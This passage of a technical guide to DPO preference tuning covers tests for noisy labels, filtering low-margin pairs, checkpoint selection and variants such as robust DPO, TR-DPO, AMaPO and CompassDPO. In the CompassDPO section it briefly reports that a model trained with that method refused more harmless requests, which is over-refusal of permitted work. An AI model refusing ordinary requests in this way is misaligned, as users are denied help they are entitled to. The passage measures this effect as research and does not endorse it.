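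### Tests that separate the causes

The tests below start with the cheapest. Each one narrows down what the next has to explain.

The first test is whether the setup can overfit 100 pairs. The answers in each pair should still differ after truncation, and each pair should have a different prompt so that the labels can't contradict each other. After about 50 epochs at a constant learning rate, a working setup should make every margin positive and bring the average loss below about 0.05. If it doesn't, the next step is to try again with a learning rate ten times higher. If that fails too, the code or the data format probably has a fault, and there is no point in studying the labels yet. Success shows that the setup can memorize 100 pairs, but not that it can memorize 60,000.

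The next step is to train two policies for three epochs on a few thousand pairs, again with one pair per prompt. One policy uses the real labels, and the other uses labels chosen by coin toss. Random labels contain nothing that generalizes, so the second policy's margin on fresh pairs should stay near zero, and any later growth must come from memorization.

| Real labels, first epoch | Random labels, later epochs | What to suspect |
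|---|---|---|
| Flat | Rises | Very noisy labels, or pairs too hard for the model |
| Flat | Flat | Settings, capacity or a remaining fault |
| Rises, then levels off | Rises | Moderate noise, or a general pattern the policy has finished learning |
| Rises, then levels off | Flat | Too little capacity or too low a learning rate to memorize |

If the settings or the capacity look responsible, it helps to change one thing at a time. The learning rate comes first because it is the easiest to change, and tripling it is usually enough to see a difference. Adapter rank comes next. LoRA multiplies the adapter's output by alpha divided by the rank, so doubling the rank alone halves that multiplier and can hide the benefit. Doubling alpha as well keeps the multiplier the same. Moving to a larger model takes the most compute and is the hardest to interpret, because the reference model changes too.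 Raising β is not a useful test, since it increases the logged margin even if the policy moves no further.

If noisy labels seem to be the cause, this can be checked by splitting the first-epoch or held-out margins by how strongly the raters agreed. Noise should produce large margins on unanimous pairs and small ones on split votes. If the margins are also flat on unanimous pairs, disagreement isn't the main problem, and the pairs may be too hard. Some datasets with only one label per pair, such as UltraFeedback, include a score for each answer, and the difference between the scores can stand in for agreement.

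A clear split between pairs with similar ratings and the rest doesn't mean that removing the similar pairs will improve the answers. Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum rating difference for including a pair in training from 1 to 5 points, and the length-controlled win rate changed by at most 2.4 points. They ran each setting only once and used GPT-4o both to rate the answers and to judge the results, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

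The last test is to mix the 50 pairs with the lowest margins with 50 random pairs, hide the original labels, and relabel all 100 by hand. If you disagree with the original label on 30 of the low-margin pairs and 8 of the random ones, the low margins mostly come from wrong labels. If the two counts are similar, the low-margin pairs are probably hard but correctly labelled. The margins have to come from a policy that hasn't trained on these pairs, because a policy that has memorized a wrong label gives that pair a large positive margin. Training on one half of the data and scoring the other half avoids this problem.

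### Whether to drop low-margin pairs

Researchers disagree about what to do with low-margin pairs. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) treats many of them as noise. Its method, Reward Margin Optimization, first trains a trial model on the whole dataset. It then removes a pair if the starting model gave the rejected answer the higher probability and the gap is even wider in the trial model. It also removes some of the pairs whose margin remains close to zero.

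Ru and colleagues used HH-RLHF data and four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out 6% of the pairs raised length-controlled win rates by 2.1 to 3.7 points. When the researchers also arranged each batch to contain a wide range of margins, the filter added only 0.0 to 1.6 points. The standard error of the raw win rates was about 1.8 points, so the filter's benefit is plausible but not well established. In tests on one model, the win rate peaked when the filter removed 10% of the pairs and fell when it removed more, which the researchers attribute to the loss of informative pairs.

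The published formula for filtering pairs contradicts the text, so anyone reproducing this work should check the code. The formula keeps pairs with small margins and discards those with large ones. The margins vary by more than 100 nats and the threshold was 14, so the published formula would have removed most of the dataset. The researchers removed only 6%, so their code probably follows the text.

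Qi and colleagues take the opposite approach and train only on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They argue that these pairs teach the most because the DPO gradient is larger when the margin is small. They compute the margins with a Llama-3 model that has already been through preference tuning, then train a different model, Tulu3-Llama3.1-8B-SFT, on the selected pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

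| Dataset | Lowest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat a random sample on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points, about one standard error for 805 prompts. When Qi and colleagues trained separate reward models on the same selection, it beat the random sample by larger amounts, but the full dataset gave a better overall score on three of the four datasets.

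Their argument about gradients covers only margins of zero or more. But they rank pairs by signed margin, so they first select the pairs where the scoring model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. If it scores the rejected response higher in more than 10% of pairs, every selected pair has a negative margin. The DPO gradient is even larger on these pairs, but it helps only if the label is right and the scoring model is wrong.

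The two methods also use different margins. Ru and colleagues take the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities without a reference model, so their margin depends heavily on answer length. Qi and colleagues use the implicit reward. A correctly labelled pair with a long chosen answer and a short rejected one can have a very low margin on the first measure and a normal one on the second.

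The amount of noise in the data could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose a scoring model picks the better answer 90% of the time, whether or not the label is correct. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs:

| Wrong labels in the dataset | Disputed pairs with a wrong label | Disputed pairs with a correct label | Share of disputed pairs with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
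| 25% | 2,250 | 750 | 75% |

With 5% wrong labels, most of the disputed pairs are hard examples with correct labels, so filtering them out would discard useful data. With 25%, close to the estimates for HH-RLHF, three quarters of the disputed pairs are mislabeled. Ru and colleagues got most of their results on HH-RLHF, so each method may be right for the data it was tested on.

One result from Qi and colleagues suggests that wrong labels are concentrated among the pairs with the very lowest margins. When they trained reward models on the lowest-margin pairs in SHP, the overall score was 0.63 with 5% of the pairs, 0.71 with 10% and 0.70 with the whole dataset. SHP has 385,000 pairs, so 5% is still about 19,000, more than twice as many as in the Skywork selection that scored 0.76, and a shortage of data seems unlikely to explain the low score. Wrong labels would explain it, but nobody has checked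 the labels on those pairs.

In a direct test, careful raters would relabel several thousand low-margin pairs without seeing the original labels. Researchers could then train one policy on the pairs whose labels the raters confirmed, one on the pairs whose labels they rejected and one on a random sample of the same size. If the policy trained on confirmed pairs beats the one trained on the random sample, and the policy trained on rejected pairs does worse, low-margin pairs are worth keeping once someone has checked their labels. Until someone runs this test, relabelling by hand is the best guide for a particular dataset. The low-margin pairs are worth keeping if most of their labels are right, and worth removing or correcting if most are wrong.

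## Choosing a checkpoint and changing the next run

A developer who has already seen the curves can find a reason to prefer almost any checkpoint, so it's better to write down a selection rule before training starts. This one puts the cheap measurements first:

1. Discard any checkpoint with a fault in its log. Also discard any that does worse than the starting model on a fixed set of checks, such as refusals, output format and code tests, by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.
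2. Find the remaining checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy. Keep it and any others that a paired test puts within two standard errors of it.
3. Have a judge compare the shortlisted checkpoints' answers to a set of development prompts, and take the winner. If the difference is within two standard errors, take the checkpoint with the lower KL divergence from the reference model.
4. Compare the winner with the starting model once, on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps, and report that result.

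The rule does not use the mean margin to choose a checkpoint. Step 2 is the weakest part of the rule, because ranking accuracy kept rising in Chen and colleagues' run while the win rate fell. The step is meant to save judging costs, so a developer who can afford it should also judge one early checkpoint, regardless of its ranking accuracy.

Step 4 is there because the winner of a noisy comparison tends to look better than it is. If three equally good checkpoints each have a measured win rate with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the errors are independent, the highest measured win rate will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

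Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, separated their prompts in this way, tuning settings on 500, comparing variants on another 400 and confirming the results on 800 more. The 8-billion-parameter model they selected beat their DPO model on 68.0% of the 400 prompts and 65.3% of the 800. Selection probably doesn't explain the drop, because the win rates of nine of the ten other methods also fell, by 2.6 points on average. Every method was compared against the same DPO model's answers, so the larger set of prompts may have suited that model better.

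### A worked choice

The numbers in this example are invented. The starting model passes 91% of the fixed checks, and the tolerance is two points.

| | Step 300 | Step 900 | Step 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean held-out margin | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Held-out accuracy (2,000 pairs) | 74.0% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Fixed checks passed | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 300 | 310 | 405 |

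All three checkpoints pass the fixed checks. Step 1,800 has the highest accuracy, so the paired tests compare the others with it. It corrects 190 of step 300's errors and makes 110 new ones, a net gain of 80 pairs, or 4.6 standard deviations, so step 300 is no longer a candidate. It corrects 120 of step 900's errors and makes 104 new ones, a net gain of 16 pairs, or only 1.1 standard deviations, so step 900 remains a candidate.

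The judge then compares the two checkpoints' answers to 500 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. Step 900 wins in both orders on 190 prompts, step 1,800 wins in both on 130, and the verdicts on the other 180 are split. Counting each split as half a win, step 900 scores 56%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Step 1,800's answers are 95 tokens longer, and AI judges tend to favor longer answers, so correcting for length would probably widen the gap. On 800 unused prompts, step 900 beats the starting model 58% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 61%.

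The checkpoint with the largest margin is not the best one, even though it also has the highest accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have picked the best one here, but it didn't for any of the three models that Barla and colleagues tested.

### Memorization and noisy labels

If a training probe shows memorization and the generated answers have become worse, the simplest changes are fewer epochs and a lower learning rate. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-epoch run of ordinary DPO on Pythia 2.8B in which a small share of the pairs came to supply much of the gradient, while validation margin and accuracy levelled off or declined. But the paper didn't measure whether the extra epochs made the answers worse, and Zephyr-7B-β's benchmark scores improved over three epochs, so memorization alone is not enough reason to shorten a run.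 The evidence for a lower learning rate is less direct. Kruzhilov's run with half the learning rate produced better answers, but it also used twice the β.

The usual remedy for noisy labels is label smoothing, as in cDPO. If ε is the assumed share of wrong labels, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) × log σ(margin) − ε × log σ(−margin)

This stops the margin from growing indefinitely, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues tested it by flipping some training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. They measured how often GPT-4.1 mini judged Pythia 2.8B's answer to be safer than the dataset's chosen answer.

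| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing (cDPO) | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2% | 45.3% | 46.5% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 44.4% | 46.3% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 43.9% | 44.1% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 42.7% | 43.0% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so label smoothing made no clear difference. At every noise level, one of the study's two safety classifiers flagged more answers as unsafe from the models trained with label smoothing than from those trained with DPO. On Llama-3-8B with the original labels, label smoothing scored 59.5% and DPO scored 69.2%.

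Robust DPO, which Hugging Face offers in TRL as `robust`, corrects the loss so that its average over randomly flipped labels equals the loss on clean ones:

loss = [−(1 − ε) × log σ(margin) + ε × log σ(−margin)] / (1 − 2ε)

The numerator of the robust DPO loss differs from that of label smoothing by only one sign, but this reverses the effect on large margins. The pressure to widen a pair's margin never fades to zero, so a robust DPO run can show much larger margins than a DPO run on the same data. Robust DPO scored 82.1% on Llama-3-8B. Some of its gain in that comparison may come from this stronger push, since the labels had no added noise.

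### Displacement

When chosen answers lose too much probability, a developer can add a term to the loss that rewards the policy for keeping them likely:

loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(chosen)

where λ sets the strength of the term. TRL supports this by combining its `sigmoid` and `sft` losses with separate weights. The best evidence for it is the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where it worked, though less well than training on selected pairs.

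The term also trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers, which helps only if those answers are good. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a chosen answer may be the less harmful of two bad ones. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the chosen answers alone, its safety win rate fell from 69.1% to 25.1%. With data like this, removing the pairs that cause the displacement is safer than rewarding the policy for imitating their chosen answers.

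### Fresh pairs and an updated reference model

Once a policy has moved far from the reference model, its answers may differ greatly from those in the training pairs. One option is to sample several new answers per prompt from the current policy, label them and train on the resulting pairs. The earlier finding that online methods produce models that generate better answers than offline methods do gives this approach some support.

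Two recent studies used a version of the idea without testing it. Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, sampled five answers per prompt from the instruction-tuned models they were about to train. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, did the same with eight. Both studies used ratings from PairRM, a scoring model, to form pairs from the answers. Neither trained the same models on the original pairs for comparison, and both sampled only before training, not as the policy changed.

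Gorbatovski and colleagues' own proposal is to update the reference model during training. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps. A soft update happens at every step and mixes the weights:

new reference weights = α × policy weights + (1 − α) × old reference weights

Updating the reference model brings the margins back towards zero, so pairs whose weight in the update had faded regain most of it. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO gets stuck once the chosen answers start losing probability, because the loss surface becomes too flat to reverse the fall. They call their method TR-DPO, after the trust-region methods it resembles. These are its win rates on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4, with length control on AlpacaEval 2:

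| Model and benchmark | DPO | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

The gains are large for the base model and small for the instruction-tuned one. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figures from another team's earlier paper and replicated its setup, so differences between the two teams' training runs may explain part of the gap. Results with Pythia models were mixed, and at 6.9 billion parameters, soft updates did worse than ordinary DPO on both HH-RLHF and TL;DR.

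The update interval doesn't carry over between models either. Copying the policy every 32 steps worked for Llama-3, but with Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, copying it every 64 steps won 30% of comparisons with DPO and lost 51%.

If the reference model is updated during training, the logged margin no longer measures total progress. With hard updates, it covers only the steps since the last update. With soft updates at α = 0.6, the reference model follows the policy so closely that the margin reflects less than two steps' worth of movement. Measuring total progress requires a separate script that scores the policy against the original reference model. TRL's `sync_ref_model` option updates the reference model, but it doesn't work with precomputed reference log-probabilities or with adapter training that keeps no separate reference model.

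### AMaPO and CompassDPO

Two methods from 2026 change how much each pair contributes to training, but they treat low-margin pairs in nearly opposite ways. AMaPO gives them more weight, while CompassDPO limits their influence and can reverse their labels.

AMaPO builds on SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by answer length. For each pair, SimPO calculates

gap = β × [log π(chosen) / chosen length − log π(rejected) / rejected length]

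and uses the loss −log σ(gap − γ), where γ is the same constant for every pair. Deng and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on pairs the policy already ranks correctly, and that DPO also pushes too weakly on the ones it gets wrong. AMaPO therefore gives each pair its own γ. In each batch, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the gaps, and then

difficulty = max(mean × (mean − gap) / standard deviation, 0)

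A pair with a difficulty of zero gets γ = 0, and any other pair gets γ = β × e^difficulty. Suppose β is 3, the batch mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2:

| Gap | γ | Weight in the update, σ(γ − gap) |
|---|---|---|
| -1.0 | 8.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The formula gives no margin only to pairs with an above-average gap, although Deng and colleagues describe the method as giving no margin to correctly ranked pairs. The pair at 0.9 is ranked correctly but still gets almost the full push, while a pair just above the average gets about a quarter as much. If the batch mean is negative, the formula instead gives the extra margin to the above-average pairs.

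On AlpacaEval 2, AMaPO's length-controlled win rates were 1.4 to 4.4 points higher than SimPO's across four models. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of subtle preferences, was 0.6 to 1.7 points higher. But removing parts of the method gave inconsistent results. On Llama-3-8B-Base, the full version had the best length-controlled win rate. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dropping the rule that sets γ to zero for easy pairs raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%, although the MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. It's therefore unclear whether AMaPO's gains come from this rule.

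CompassDPO keeps the DPO margin and reference model. After the first 30% of training, it finds the few pairs in each batch with the most negative margins and mixes their loss with the loss for the opposite label:

mixed loss = (1 − w) × −log σ(margin) + w × −log σ(−margin)

Most pairs have a w of zero, and the average w in a batch can't exceed 0.3. For a pair with w = 1, CompassDPO trains on the reversed label. It then lowers the highest 30% of losses in the batch part of the way to the threshold that separates them from the rest, so that no single pair dominates the update.

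Liu and colleagues trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF and measured the same safety win rate as in the label-flipping test:

| Model | DPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.2% | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 83.8% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 88.9% | 90.2% |

Dr.DPO, an earlier method that reduces the influence of high-loss pairs, achieves most of CompassDPO's gain over DPO. CompassDPO scored higher than Dr.DPO on all four models, but by only 1.3 to 2.5 points, which is at most about two standard errors on any one model. With 30% of the labels flipped, Pythia 2.8B scored 55.1% with CompassDPO, 52.9% with Dr.DPO and 41.8% with DPO. In a separate test, Llama-3.2-3B refused more harmless requests when trained with CompassDPO than with DPO, so some of CompassDPO's safety gain may come from greater caution.

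The choice between these approaches, like the choice to filter pairs, depends on whether low-margin pairs are hard or mislabelled. CompassDPO may train on the wrong answer if their labels are right, while AMaPO trains hardest on the errors if they are wrong. So far only each method's developers have evaluated it, and neither team tested the other's method, so a hand-relabelled sample is again the better guide.

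### How other losses change the margin

A margin from one loss can't be compared directly with a margin from another. Take the first section's worked pair, in which the chosen answer rises from -250 to -245 nats and the rejected answer falls from -260 to -275, and suppose they have 250 and 200 tokens. The probabilities are the same in every row of this table:

| Loss and quantity | Before training | After training | Target |
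|---|---|---|---|
| DPO margin, β = 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 | None |
| DPO margin with label smoothing of 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.20 |
| IPO log-ratio gap in nats, β = 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| SimPO gap, β = 2 | 0.60 | 0.79 | None |
| ξ-DPO ratio gap | 0.13 | 0.17 | Set for each dataset |
| Uncertainty-normalized score | -0.40 | 1.31 | None |

IPO's target for the gap movement is 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 nats at β = 0.01. This pair is past that target, so IPO would push its gap back down. The target is equivalent to a margin of 0.5, so an IPO run can be finished at a margin where a DPO run has barely started. The label-smoothing target is a margin of 2.20, which corresponds to a gap movement of 22 nats at β = 0.1.

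SimPO has no reference model to subtract, so its gap normally isn't zero before training, and a positive gap may reflect what the model could already do. The loss is 0.693 when the gap equals γ and keeps falling as the gap grows beyond it, so γ isn't a target for the gap. The best γ depends heavily on the data. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on pairs whose answers were close in reward. The win rate was 3.2% with γ = 6 and 49.5% with γ = 1.

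Fan and colleagues' own method, ξ-DPO, removes β by dividing the difference between the two per-token log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum. This ratio gap always lies between -1 and 1. Training raises it towards a target, ξ, and pairs that have passed the target barely affect the loss. Fan and colleagues set ξ at the 95th percentile of the starting model's ratio gaps for datasets built with a strong reward model, and at the 99.9th for those built with a weaker one. The targets ranged from 0.28 to 0.90 across four datasets, so a ratio gap of 0.3 is past the target on one dataset and a third of the way there on another. ξ-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's in all four settings, but AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant with an adaptive margin, beat ξ-DPO in one.

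Khorasani and colleagues also use data on how strongly raters preferred an answer. Their best-performing version calculates

score = (β × difference in log-probability change per token − strength margin) / prompt scale

The strength margin is larger when the raters' preference was stronger. A small network produces the prompt scale, which lies between 0.5 and 2 and is meant to reflect how uncertain judgments on a prompt are. The same movement in log-probability can therefore count four times as much on one prompt as on another. The table's row assumes a β of 22.5, a strength margin of 0.5 and a scale of 1.25. The score is negative when the policy hasn't moved, so a negative value early in training doesn't mean the policy has moved the wrong way.

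Fixing every prompt's scale at 1 lowered this version's win rate against DPO from 65.3% to 56.6% on the 800 confirmation prompts, which suggests the learned scale is useful. But Khorasani and colleagues used a single training seed and didn't fully retune the competing methods.

Runs trained with different losses can be compared using their saved log-probabilities. For each run, the measure is how many nats the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses has moved from its value under the same fixed reference model, on the same held-out pairs, both in total and per token. Ranking accuracy and win rate can also be compared, because neither depends on the training loss.
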